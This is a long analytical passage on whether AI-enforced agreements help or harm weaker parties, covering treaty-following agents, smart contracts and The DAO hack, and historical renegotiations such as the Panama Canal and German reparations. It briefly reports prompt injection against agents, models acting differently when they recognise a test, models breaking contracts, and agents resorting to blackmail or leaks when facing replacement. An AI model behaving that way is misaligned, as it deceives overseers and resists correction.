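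Neural networks are harder to read than any of these programs because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä suggests that AI systems might be worse than people at judging one another's honesty, because separately trained systems lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted people to living together. She adds that even a system that has made itself fully readable might have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

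Hardware can solve part of the problem. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement that identifies the exact software running on it. The small country could use this to confirm every morning that the port controller still runs the version both sides approved, but it wouldn't know how that version would behave in situations nobody had tested.

### Watching the mine and judging a breach

AI adds the most, at the least risk, when it monitors compliance. For example, a system could continuously compare the weight of ore at the port with satellite images of the pit, the mine's electricity use and the number of lorries on the road. It could catch smuggling that a yearly audit would miss, and it would cost far less than a permanent team of inspectors.

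However, a party that can't change the enforcer's program may still be able to feed it false data. The small country might divert some ore before it reaches the scales. The neighbour could cheat even if every reading is accurate. If its mining company sells the ore to its own factory at a third of the market price, the small country's royalty falls by two thirds. To catch this, the enforcer would have to judge what a fair price is. Some activities are also hard to observe. Forethought worries that a country might secretly build up the technologies it needs to break out of a power-sharing treaty.

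Older software could check whether a payment arrived on time, which takes only simple arithmetic, but not whether a price was fair or a delay reasonable, which takes judgment. Language models can apply words like "fair" and "reasonable" to facts, but they also bring new weaknesses. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads, or who forge credentials. And when an agreement relies on vague words, the model's interpretation determines what the terms mean in practice, which gives influence to whoever trained the model.

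### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to build enforcement into the AI agents that do a state's everyday work. A treaty-following agent obeys its government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. If the lease were such a treaty and the neighbour's finance ministry told its payment agent to withhold this year's royalty, the agent would refuse.

Before acting, the agent looks for provisions that the order might violate and finds the payment clause. It considers the plausible interpretations of the clause. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body that the treaty has set up. It then estimates how likely it is that withholding the money would be a breach. If the likelihood exceeds the legal risk that the treaty allows, the agent refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative. A full analysis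 before every action would take too many resources, so the article suggests that agents could reuse the reasoning of others that faced similar cases and save full analysis for doubtful ones.

If the agents refuse to breach a treaty, nobody has to punish them for a breach. The design could also make inspections less intrusive. Rivals often reject arms control because they fear inspectors will learn their secrets. Weaker states could benefit in particular. A country that is behind in AI may doubt that the leading country will keep a promise to share the benefits once the gap has widened. According to the article, treaty-following agents could make such promises "nearly irrevocable". This would still depend on the treaty's text, because a treaty-following agent can help its government withdraw if the text allows it.

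The obvious weakness is that a government can bypass these agents. The article notes that a state might route a forbidden order through another department's agents, and a ministry could also ask a human official to stop the payment. A subtler problem is that language models tend to agree with their users, so each state's agents might favour interpretations that suit their own government. The two sets of agents could then apply the same clause in opposite ways.

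An agent's written reasoning may not reveal this, because the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that produced its answer. The article reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described how lawyers identify a rule of customary international law, but reached their own answers through a general literature search that included unsuitable sources. The parties could instead test the agents until both accept their conclusions, however the agents reach them. But some models have behaved differently when they recognised a test, and a few weeks of testing can't cover every dispute that might arise in sixty years.

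### Systems that act against their own builder

An agent's refusal achieves little if its government can break the treaty without the agent's help. Forethought also considers systems that penalise a breach afterwards. A state could give an AI system the power to retaliate against a treaty partner that cheats, even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders were dead. An AI version could be much less crude, for example by responding to a small violation with a small penalty.

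A state could also arrange to penalise itself for breaking a treaty. It would install the treaty's terms in an AI system that can damage the state's own assets, and let the other side inspect the system. In the 100-unit example, a party that would gain 15 units by breaking the agreement would end up 5 units worse off if its own system then destroyed 20 units of its property. The penalty P comes from the party that might leave, so the other side doesn't need to be strong enough to impose it. In the lithium case, the neighbour might give such a system control of some valuable equipment. The small country could then count on its royalties even though it couldn't punish the neighbour.

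A device like this needs to be very accurate. If it wrongly detects a breach in 1 percent of years, the chance of at least one false penalty over sixty years is about 45 percent. A smaller penalty would make these errors less harmful but would also deter less. Humans could correct the errors on appeal, but they could also cancel deserved penalties.

The device also has to be what its builder claims it is. Forethought notes that the problem of observing the other side's conduct reappears here, since it may be hard to verify what their system would do. The builder owns the site, employs the engineers and has the strongest motive to leave itself a hidden switch. The small country would have to find any such switch in equipment designed by a much richer state.

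### An enforcer that both sides build

The parties could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military, controlled by AI systems that must enforce a power-sharing deal and strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. In the past, the temptation to capture such a strong force would have been too great. Forethought suggests that AI could change this, because a system that both sides designed might be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

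Leskelä describes a more modest arrangement, in which a central system only verifies whether each party intends to keep its commitments and leaves punishment to others. If several parties of similar ability build the system together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. The system would have to be far more capable than the agents it examines, and even a large advantage might not be enough. Human brains are vastly more complex than salamander brains, yet nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. The system would also have to keep growing as the parties became more capable, and at some point the resources it needs might exceed the value of the agreements.

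The need for builders of similar ability is a serious limitation for unfair agreements, because their parties are usually unequal. The neighbour would provide most of the money, chips and engineers for a joint enforcer of the lithium lease. The small country could hire outside auditors, or insist on a system that many other states already use and have examined. If the neighbour still biased the enforcer, the small country would be worse off than without one, since the enforcer would hold the small country to the lease but overlook the neighbour's breaches. Newer versions of an impartial enforcer would also have to keep its aims.

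Experiments suggest that AI agents would make good use of a trustworthy enforcer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly, though all would gain from cooperation. When the models played once with no other arrangement, they consistently acted selfishly. The study then tested four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, letting players see a new partner's record, offering a mediator that would act for anyone who delegated the decision to it, and letting players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The mediators and the payment contracts produced the most cooperation, and repetition worked much less well when partners changed.

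Both remedies depend on an enforcer that never cheats. The rules of the game provided one, but in the lithium case the parties would have to build it and find a way to trust it.

### Contracts that code executes

A simpler kind of enforcer already exists for payments. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, each checking new entries independently. A smart contract is a program on this ledger that can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. All the computers run the same program, so no single operator can stop a payment. An attested chip could run the same contract on one machine at lower cost, but the parties would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

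A smart contract can pay out only money that it controls. Forethought notes that escrow, in which a third party holds money until the conditions for its release are met, similarly cannot hold wealth that nobody has yet. The neighbour would never deposit sixty years of royalties on the day of signing. The lease could instead require lithium buyers to pay into a smart contract that immediately forwards 4 percent to the small country, but this would work only until the neighbour told its buyers to pay somewhere else.

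Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether language models cooperate better when code executes their contracts. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a small board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. Without contracts, they could promise to pay for each other's steps, but they broke 32 percent of these promises on average. A contract in code made the payments automatically, and a player who had run out of the promised chips scored zero. Across six models and 80 boards, the players' combined score rose from 77 percent of the maximum without contracts to 89 percent with them.

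On some boards, Red could finish alone but Blue, the weaker player, needed Red's help. The automatic contracts raised Blue's average score on these boards by 68 percent and left Red's about the same. This is direct evidence for the view that firm enforcement protects the weak, but the result may be partly due to poor bargaining by the models. Red rarely used its stronger position, and about half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. In another version, the players negotiated over points instead of squares, which made Red's advantage easier to use. These contracts were often very unequal, and in 39 percent of cases only one player received anything from the other. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Wyse and colleagues used fairly weak models by 2026 standards, and stronger ones might also find ways to exploit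 contracts over squares.

The researchers also tested contracts in ordinary language, with another model reading the whole negotiation to decide which steps the agreement covered. On boards where the players needed each other equally, both players finished in 46 percent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with contracts in code. The judging model was accurate, but the ordinary-language contracts did worse because the players tended to assume that their loosely worded agreement already covered what they needed and stopped making further trades. Precise terms worked better in this small and predictable game, but over sixty years of unexpected events, a contract in rigid code could easily do worse than one that leaves room for judgment.

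### The DAO and the power to override

Smart contracts had an early test in 2016, when thousands of people invested about 150 million dollars in The DAO, a fund with no managers that ran on Ethereum. Investors would vote on projects, and smart contracts would hold and pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any plain-language description of it.

Because of a mistake in the code, the program sent investors the money they withdrew before reducing their balances. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived. The DAO kept paying because its record of the balance had not changed yet. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth more than 50 million dollars. The programmers had not foreseen that their terms permitted this, but the software carried out those terms exactly as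 written. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft, since the code allowed it and the code was the contract.

The same code then held the stolen money in a separate fund for several weeks before anyone could withdraw it, which gave Ethereum's community time to respond. Developers wrote a new version of the Ethereum software that would move the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to the new version, which undid the theft. A minority objected that a ledger protects nobody if its operators can rewrite it, and kept running the original software. Their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

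No single person could have reversed the theft, but a large enough group of operators could, once they agreed to. Something similar is true of every design described above. A government can retrain its treaty-following agents, engineers can disconnect a system that would damage their own country, and two states that built an enforcer together can agree to dismantle it. When people call such a system impossible to override, they mean that the people who could override it are unlikely to cooperate.

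Ethereum's later history suggests that not everyone can expect such a rescue. In November 2017, a user's error permanently froze about 500,000 ether in digital wallets that relied on code from the company Parity. The owners asked for another software change, but the community did not adopt one. The DAO's investors had held about a seventh of all ether, so many of the people who decided on the first rescue had a stake in it. A small country asking the operators of a global payment system to suspend its lithium lease would have much less influence.

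### How dependable present agents are

Current models are unreliable parties to a contract. After the negotiations, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* had the same three models carry out catering contracts with partners that honoured the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs and then stopped. This is what the limited-commitment models predict. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make breaches less common.

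The researchers had instructed these models to maximise their own returns, an instruction nobody would give an enforcer. When the researchers told them not to break the contract first, or described incentives to keep it, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games. This large improvement came from a few added sentences, which anyone who can edit an agent's instructions could delete. An enforcer would need a commitment to the agreement that its owner's instructions cannot remove.

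An enforcer must also do only what the agreement authorises. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading language-model agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when a newer version was about to replace them, or when their company changed direction. They often did so despite direct orders not to. An enforcer that disregarded its limits could seize the wrong cargo or punish conduct that the agreement allows. It would also face replacement many times over sixty years. According to the article, today's agents are too brittle for its proposal, but suitable ones are likely in the near to medium term.

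Narrower kinds of enforcement don't require such agents. Ordinary software can already meter ore, compare payments with a schedule and lock equipment, much as lenders can remotely disable a financed car. These methods work best on obligations that concern a physical thing in a known place. In the lithium lease, those are mostly the small country's obligations. The neighbour's main obligation is to keep paying for sixty years out of money it has not yet earned, and enforcing that would require one of the more ambitious designs. Automatic enforcement is therefore likely to bind the weaker party first, unless the parties insist on binding both at the same time.

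## Renegotiation between states and between firms

Renegotiation is the only route of revision that needs the stronger party's consent, so it depends on what that party would lose by refusing. In the 100-unit example, A holds 80 units. If A refuses B's request for more, B might stop performing, which would leave A with its outside option of 50. If A thinks this is as likely as not, refusing is worth 65 units to it on average, and it gains from any concession smaller than 15. A might also concede because it fears unrest that would damage whatever it gets from the agreement, or because it spends 20 units a year on guards and inspectors to hold B to the terms, which reduces the value of its 80 units to 60. A party under none of these pressures loses nothing by refusing.

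### The Panama Canal

Panama broke away from Colombia in November 1903 with American support. Two weeks later its envoy, the French engineer Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed a treaty with the US Secretary of State, John Hay. The United States guaranteed Panama's independence, and Panama granted it "in perpetuity the use, occupation and control" of a strip of land for a canal. Without the guarantee, Colombia might have retaken Panama, so Panama's disagreement point was very poor. Hay admitted that a Panamanian patriot could object to many points in the treaty.

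The two governments revised the treaty in 1936 and 1955 but kept the perpetual grant. The United States gave up its right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs and agreed to equal working conditions for Panamanians in the Canal Zone. These were small concessions for Washington, which seems to have made them more because it wanted good relations with Latin America than because of any threat to the canal.

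Panamanian pressure increased after the Suez Crisis of 1956, according to the diplomatic oral-history association ADST. The Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume XII, American Republics* records that President Kennedy's staff circulated a memorandum headed "Renegotiation of Panama Canal Treaty" in September 1961. No new treaty followed, but in 1962 Kennedy's government agreed that Panama's flag could fly beside the American one at civilian sites in the Canal Zone. Lawrence (2017), writing for the US National Archives, reports that Americans there were not honouring this agreement on 9 January 1964, when Panamanian students marched to the Zone's high school with their flag. Several days of rioting followed. The history site Not Even Past counts 21 Panamanians and four American soldiers dead, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the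 1978 Debate Over the Panama Canal Treaties* counts 23 Panamanians and three Americans. Panama broke off diplomatic relations and demanded a new treaty.

The riots forced the first large concession. That December President Lyndon Johnson, in his *Remarks on the Decision To Build a Sea Level Canal* (1964), offered to negotiate "an entirely new treaty" and announced plans for a second canal, without locks, somewhere in the region. According to *U.S. To Plan New Isthmus Canal* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, officials told reporters that American interest in the old canal would then shrink to "a negligible point". A second canal would have improved the American outside option and weakened Panama's position, but nobody ever built it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also advised that the United States could replace its military bases in the Zone with comparable facilities elsewhere only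 at a substantial price.

The United States gave up much less by offering to negotiate than it would have by conceding. According to an analysis republished by the history site Bunk, Johnson, Nixon and Ford all used the promise of a new treaty to contain unrest. Negotiators drafted treaties in 1967 that would have given Panama a share of the tolls and a part in running the Zone, but these never took effect. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, agreed with Panama's foreign minister on eight principles, which included Panamanian sovereignty over the Zone.

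Kissinger told President Ford in May 1975 that without a treaty he expected "harassment, demonstrations, bombing of embassies", and that the American position "looks like pure colonialism" (National Security Archive, *The Panama Canal Treaty Declassified*, 2025). The chief negotiator, Ellsworth Bunker, added that failure could damage relations throughout Latin America and hamper the canal's operation. But Congress strongly opposed a treaty. In July 1975, officials discussed how to avoid finishing the talks before the end of 1976, a presidential election year (minutes, Ford Library).

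The United States made the decisive offer in May 1977, under President Carter. It had wanted to keep control of the canal until 2025, but now agreed to hand it over on 31 December 1999 and withdraw all its troops. In return, Panama had to keep the canal permanently neutral. Without that condition, the Senate would probably have rejected the treaty. Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties that September, and the Senate approved them the following spring. Panama took over the canal at noon on the last day of 1999, as Roos describes.

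Panama therefore waited 13 years after the riots for a treaty and another 22 for the canal. The result is still not entirely secure. In his January 2025 inaugural address, President Trump said of the canal, "we're taking it back", and his Secretary of State then claimed that a Chinese company's presence violated the neutrality clause. Panama would benefit from perfect enforcement that began in 1977, but perfect enforcement that began in 1903 would have protected the perpetual grant.

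### German reparations

The terms of Germany's reparations after the First World War changed much faster. According to *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks, 1978), the Allies imposed the London Schedule of Payments in May 1921, which set the debt at 132 billion gold marks, or about 33 billion dollars. *The reparation problem, 1918-1924* reports that 82 billion of this took the form of "Series C" bonds, which Marks says the Allies created to persuade their own voters that Germany would pay the full sum. The real demand was the remaining 50 billion, no more than Germany had offered that April.

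Germany accepted the schedule because Allied troops occupied the area around Düsseldorf and the Allies ran customs posts in western Germany. It paid the first billion in full that summer. The Allies then gave up the customs posts, and payments fell off. In 1922 Germany paid about 435 million marks in cash out of a little over 3 billion due, though it also delivered some coal and timber. The Allies allowed a partial moratorium in March and accepted treasury bills instead of cash in August. They had to make both concessions because Germany was not paying. The German currency was collapsing, and the Allies disagreed about how to respond. Britain believed its own trade depended on a German recovery and wanted to suspend payments for four years. France would agree to a suspension only if it could seize mines, forests or customs revenue as security.

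In January 1923, Germany missed its coal quota for the thirty-fourth time in 36 months, and France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its main coal region. The German government paid for passive resistance with money it did not have, which made its currency worthless. The occupation brought in nearly 900 million gold marks after expenses, but France accepted much weaker terms in August 1924 because its own currency was falling, it had little diplomatic support, and it needed American loans that depended on the approval of the bank J. P. Morgan. The new settlement, the Dawes Plan, also depended on a loan to Germany that Morgan had to raise, and the bank's representatives insisted on provisions that made it almost impossible to punish a future default.

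The Dawes Plan set payments of 1 billion marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion. Germany paid almost everything it owed under the plan, but it borrowed at least as much from abroad. As the first full payment approached, Germany asked for another revision. France's remaining means of pressure was its occupation of the Rhineland, but the peace treaty set a date for withdrawal, so an offer to leave early was worth less every year. France made that offer while it still had some value, in return for a settlement that was supposed to be permanent. The Young Plan of 1929 lowered the payments and spread them over 59 years, and Germany could postpone about two thirds of a typical payment if its economy was in trouble.

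Germany paid under the Young Plan for less than two years. Investors withdrew their money after the Nazis' success in the September 1930 election. In June 1931 President Hoover proposed a one-year halt to payments on all debts between governments. According to Marks, he did so mainly to protect private American loans to Germany. France agreed after the Americans pointed out that it would otherwise have to pay 500 million marks into a guarantee fund. At Lausanne in 1932, the creditors reduced the debt to a final payment of 3 billion marks. They privately agreed not to ratify even this unless the United States cancelled their war debts, which they knew it would not do. Germany never made the payment. A historian interviewed in the University of Wuppertal's *Reparation payments of the First World War* also attributes the cancellation mainly to American and British investors, who argued that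 the claims hurt even the countries receiving the money.

Germany paid just over 20 billion gold marks, nearly 8 billion of it before the London Schedule. Whether perfect enforcement would have collected much more depends on what Germany could afford. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1919 that the peace terms demanded far more than it could pay. Marks argues that Germany could have paid considerably more but was determined not to, and that its leaders put off reforming taxes and rescuing the currency in the hope of lower reparations. Perfect enforcement would have prevented most of the revisions if Marks is right, but if Keynes was right, the creditors would have had to reduce the debt anyway because Germany didn't have the money.

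Reparations also show that revising terms imposed by force does not always make the outcome fairer. Germany accepted the London Schedule while foreign troops stood on its territory, so the agreement was unfair in the sense that it reflected superior power. But the money was meant to pay for war damage in France and Belgium, and when Germany stopped paying, the cost of rebuilding fell on those countries.

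### Infrastructure concessions in Latin America

Judging whether renegotiation usually helps the weaker side requires more than two famous cases. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004), a World Bank study, covers more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession is a contract that lets a private operator run a service such as a toll road or a city's water supply, typically for 15 to 30 years, and charge its users. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated only if it changed significantly in a way its own terms had not provided for.

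By this measure, 30 percent of the contracts were renegotiated. Excluding telecommunications, where governments mostly sold the companies outright, the share was 41.5 percent, and in water and sanitation it was 74 percent. Renegotiation came after 2.2 years on average. The operator asked for it in 61 percent of cases, the government in 26 percent, and both together in 13 percent. The table shows the percentage of renegotiated contracts in which the terms moved in each direction.

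| Term | Moved in the operator's favour | Moved against the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices charged to users | 62 | 19 |
| Deadlines for promised investment | 69 | 18 |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31 | 17 |
| Value of assets used to calculate the operator's return | 46 | 22 |

Guasch concludes that users lost on average. They paid higher prices, waited longer for new pipes and roads, and took no part in the negotiations.

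Changes in bargaining power explain much of this. During an auction, the government can choose among several firms, but once it has signed, it needs the winner to keep the water running. It fears the political embarrassment of a failed concession and the expense of finding another operator. It also knows much less than the operator about what the service costs, so it struggles to reject a claim that the contract has become unprofitable. Firms that expect this can promise very low prices to win, then ask for more. Guasch found that, outside telecommunications, 46 percent of contracts awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated, compared with 8 percent of those negotiated directly with a single firm. He suggests that firms in direct negotiations got such good terms at the start that they had little reason to renegotiate.

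These results fit the theory that terms follow power, but they give little reason to expect that renegotiation will protect the weak. The operator was in a sense the weaker party at the auction, because competition forced it to accept a low price, and renegotiation improved its position. But it was not poor or vulnerable, and the people who paid for the improvement were often poorer than its shareholders. Firm enforcement of the original bids would have protected them, and Guasch recommends that governments hold operators to their bids even if some abandon their concessions. He adds that some renegotiation is desirable, because no contract can anticipate everything.

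This evidence is a limited test of the worry about AI enforcement. Guasch records which side asked to renegotiate and which terms changed, but not how powerful each side was when it signed. Many of these contracts were also only a few years old, while the lithium lease becomes a serious burden after decades. The data do show that a party can very quickly gain the power to demand new terms, whether or not it has the better claim to them.

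### Revision by consent under perfect enforcement

Under perfect enforcement, two parties can still change their agreement if both want to. If they fail to agree on a change, the existing agreement continues and becomes the disagreement point, so neither party will accept less than it already gets. Under weak enforcement, a failed renegotiation may instead end the agreement and leave each party with its outside option.

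Suppose a perfectly enforced agreement gives A 80 units a year and B 20, and a new joint project would add 10 units a year. Both must consent to the project, and they split the gain equally, so A then gets 85 and B gets 25. The equal split looks fair, but it leaves the old division in place, however unfair that was.

Suppose instead that they can reopen the whole deal, and that if they fail to agree, A will get 50 units and B will get 35. Together they can produce 110 units, 25 more than the 85 they would get separately. If they split this gain equally, each gets 12.5 more than its outside option, so A gets 62.5 and B gets 47.5. B therefore gets 22.5 units a year less under perfect enforcement than it would if they could renegotiate.

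This bargaining rule differs from the minimal adjustment in the earlier model of limited commitment. With no project and no penalty, minimal adjustment would raise B's share only to 35, whereas splitting the gain over outside options of 50 and 35 equally would raise it to 42.5. Equal splitting assumes that either party can credibly threaten to abandon the whole agreement to get better terms, so which rule fits better depends on whether such threats are believable. If minimal adjustment first raised B's share to 35 and the parties then split the project's gain equally, B would end up with 40. B would then lose 15 units from enforcement instead of 22.5.

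Easy renegotiation can let parties end an agreement that has become wasteful, but it can leave the unfairness in place. In the earlier case where B could produce 60 units alone and A could produce 50, they would have 10 more in total by separating. If the old split of 80 for A and 20 for B is perfectly enforced, A will release B only if it still gets at least 80, so B has to pay for its release. If they split the gain of 10 equally, B pays A 35 units a year and keeps 25, while A has 85. People who hope for easy Coasean bargaining would predict this good outcome, since the parties no longer waste 10 units by staying together. But B gives up more than half of what it produces to a former partner that contributes nothing to that production.

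B's bargaining power now comes from whatever A still wants that the agreement does not already provide. For the project that adds 10 units, B could at most demand the whole gain and end up with 30. If a project added 100, an equal split would give A 130 and B 70, and the old terms would matter much less. In the lithium case, the small country might own a second deposit that the neighbour wants, or control airspace that the neighbour's planes need to cross. It could refuse access until the neighbour agreed to pay more for the first deposit. The small country would have many such opportunities under a narrow lease, but few under a treaty that covers the whole relationship.

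Much of the pressure on the United States over Panama also came from outside the treaty. Machines guarding the Canal Zone might have kept the ships moving, but they would not have protected American embassies elsewhere or stopped other governments from condemning the United States. Perfect enforcement of a single agreement does not remove this kind of pressure. The pressure would weaken if unbreakable agreements also governed the stronger state's relations with other countries.

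Some creditors would also still forgive debts. Hoover's moratorium served American investors, who wanted Germany to repay them before it paid any government. A creditor might reduce a debt that was ruining the debtor, because a solvent debtor can pay more in the long run. An AI delegate might notice such opportunities sooner than a government worried about its voters. But creditors would make these concessions for their own gain, so they would stop once further relief no longer increased what they collected.

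### Goodwill, reputation and future partners

A favoured party might also concede when nobody can force it to. The people in charge may come to see the terms as unfair, or they may want to be known as decent partners.

Carter is the best example of goodwill in these cases. During his campaign he did not believe that Panama should control the canal, but he changed his mind after the election and wrote in his diary, "It is obvious we cheated the Panamanians out of their canal". Pressure from abroad may even have eased by then, since American intelligence analysts reported in April 1977 that Latin American support for Panama had declined. But Kissinger, who warned Ford about the consequences of refusing, had accepted Panamanian sovereignty over the Zone three years earlier. Goodwill probably made the final terms better and brought them sooner, but the riots and the fear of more unrest had kept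 the issue open until a sympathetic president took office. Goodwill seems to achieve less with less pressure behind it, since the revisions of 1936 and 1955 were real improvements but left the perpetual grant in place.

Goodwill is therefore most plausible when the concession is small compared with what the favoured party keeps and somebody has the authority to make it. Carter, for example, still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. AI delegates may not change this much, because a loyal delegate is only as generous as its principal wants.

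Reputation can give A a reason to renegotiate even without sympathy for B. If A gives up 15 units a year to B, it gains overall as long as its reputation for fairness brings in new agreements worth more than that. Future partners must be able to see what A did and tell that the old terms were unfair, and A must still need those partners. These conditions might well hold for a mining company that wants leases in 20 other countries, but they would not hold for a state that has won the AI race and controls nearly everything worth trading for.

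A party can also earn a good reputation by refusing to renegotiate. Guasch advises governments to turn down opportunistic requests because each concession encourages other operators to bid too low and ask for more later. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects worldwide between 1990 and 2001, only 48 were cancelled, and he suspects that this was too few to make refusals credible. A party that revises agreements out of kindness therefore needs a way to tell a partner in real difficulty from one that is seeing whether it will give in. Detailed monitoring by AI could help, for example by showing whether an operator's costs had risen.

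Perfect enforcement could make a reputation for generosity more valuable. A country that can never break its lease has good reason to prefer a partner that has released others from bad terms. But it would be relying on the character of the partner's government decades after signing. A clause that schedules renegotiation would be safer, because the enforcer would hold the partner to that as well.

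## Defection and exit by the weaker party

A party can stop performing or walk away without anyone's consent. In the 100-unit example, A raised B's share because B would otherwise have left, so B gained from being able to leave even though it stayed. Famous cases can't show whether weaker parties generally gain from this power, because those who break agreements differ in many ways from those who keep them. Changes in the law that make leaving harder or easier provide better evidence, because researchers can compare people under the new rule with similar people under the old one.

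### Outside options and coercion

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on making a worker's alternatives worse, for example by hiring guards. The worker accepts any contract that satisfies

value of the contract ≥ outside option − g,

where g is the amount by which the employer's coercion lowers the value of refusing. This resembles the condition for staying in an agreement under limited commitment, with g in place of the penalty P. But here the employer chooses g and has to pay for it.

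The model predicts that employers use less force on workers with better alternatives, even though those workers have more reason to leave. The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds, and success is more likely the harder the worker tries. Force lets the employer promise a lower wage, which saves money only when the work succeeds. If force cuts the promised wage by 10 units, it saves 9 units on average when success is 90 percent likely, but only 5 when success is 50 percent likely. Force is therefore worth most to an employer who demands a lot of effort. A worker with a better outside option has to be promised more, which makes effort more expensive, so the employer demands less of it and has less use for force. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the milder coercion.

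When the price of the employer's product rises, the employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it, unless the boom that raised the price also improves the worker's alternatives enough to outweigh this. Employers also use more force when it costs less, which is a reason to worry about AI systems that could watch and penalise workers at almost no cost.

### Prison for leaving a job in Victorian Britain

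Until 1875, a British worker who left before his contract ended committed a crime under the Master and Servant laws and could go to prison. An employer who broke the contract faced only a civil claim. Steinfeld (2001), in *Coercion, Contract, and Free Labor in the Nineteenth Century*, argues that many wage workers were therefore not free to quit, and that employers used these laws whenever they could to manage the cost and supply of labour. In his account, modern free wage labour appeared only late in the century, after legislation had restricted employers' remedies.

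Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, used changes in textile, iron and coal prices to study when employers prosecuted workers. When prices rose, demand for labour increased in the districts that produced these goods, and so did prosecutions. This is consistent with workers leaving for better wages during a boom and employers using the courts to hold them. Under limited commitment, an employer in that position would have had to raise wages, but the criminal law gave him a cheaper option as long as magistrates cooperated.

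They also compared counties before and after Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages rose more in counties with more past prosecutions, and they began to follow the demand for labour more closely. The limited-commitment models predict both changes when P falls. But the abolition applied to the whole country at once, so the comparison is reliable only if counties with many prosecutions had no other reason for faster wage growth. They may have had one, because Parliament also legalised peaceful picketing that year, which probably helped workers most in heavily industrial counties.

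The evidence from booms has weaknesses too. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables and tried other reasonable methods. The link between booms and prosecutions held up in half of their checks, and the test statistics were on average 74 percent as large as in the original. The link was sensitive to comparing these prosecutions with those for other offences, which may also have changed during a boom, and to allowing each region to have its own good and bad years.

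Even if the results are right, workers also gained something from the old law. Naidu and Yuchtman interpret it as a way for workers to commit themselves to contracts with lower but steadier wages. Suppose the market wage is 8 in a slump and 14 in a boom, each half of the time. A worker who dislikes risk might prefer a steady 10, even though the market wage averages 11. But as in Thomas and Worrall's model, an employer could not offer that steady wage to someone who was free to leave in a boom. Once workers could leave without fear of prison, they earned more on average but lost some of their protection against slumps. How much a worker gained from the change therefore depended on how well he could get through a slump on his own.

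### Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates

Migrants make up about 96 percent of the private workforce in the United Arab Emirates. Before 2011, a migrant's visa tied him to one employer. When his contract expired, usually after three years, he could renew it, or change jobs if his employer gave him a "No-Objection Certificate". Otherwise he had to leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly demanded substantial fees for the certificate. From January 2011, a worker whose contract had expired could change jobs without one. Workers still needed the certificate to change jobs mid-contract, so the reform made it easier to leave when a contract ended without loosening enforcement before then.

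Naidu, Nyarko and Wang found in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016) that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country. Their working paper, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (2015), compared workers whose contracts expired after the reform with those whose contracts expired before it. The workers had signed about three years earlier, when nobody was seriously discussing such a reform, so they could not have timed their contracts to benefit from it. The researchers matched government contract records with monthly payroll data covering more than 400,000 workers at about 20,000 firms, and looked at the three months before and after each contract expired.

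Under the new rule, real monthly earnings rose by about 11 percent after a contract expired, compared with the change under the old rule. Few workers had to change employers to get this increase. The reform roughly doubled the rate at which workers changed employers, but that meant only about 2 more moves per 100 contracts. The chance that a worker stayed with his employer rose by 3 to 6.4 percentage points in each of the months after expiry, because fewer workers left the country. Employers had expected to lose power, and a news report quoted one complaining that "now we will lose this control".

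Before the reform, employers could pay little because workers had nowhere else to go. Naidu and colleagues estimate that an experienced migrant received about 56 percent of the value that one more such worker added to the firm's output, and that the reform raised this share to as much as 73 percent. These estimates depend on their model, but the increase in earnings comes directly from payroll data. The data record earnings rather than hourly wages, though the researchers' estimates of hours worked did not rise. The data also omit housing and food, which employers often provide, and do not distinguish workers who resigned from those their employer let go.

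People who had not yet migrated did worse. After the reform, firms with more expiring contracts hired fewer new workers from abroad and paid them less at the start. The finding about pay was more reliable, since the finding about numbers varied more with the sample. Before the reform, a firm that wanted to keep more of its experienced workers had to raise the pay of all of them, so it let some go home and recruited replacements. Afterwards, competition raised those workers' pay anyway, so firms had much less reason to let them go and needed fewer recruits. New recruits may also have accepted lower starting pay because they expected to earn more once their first contract ended.

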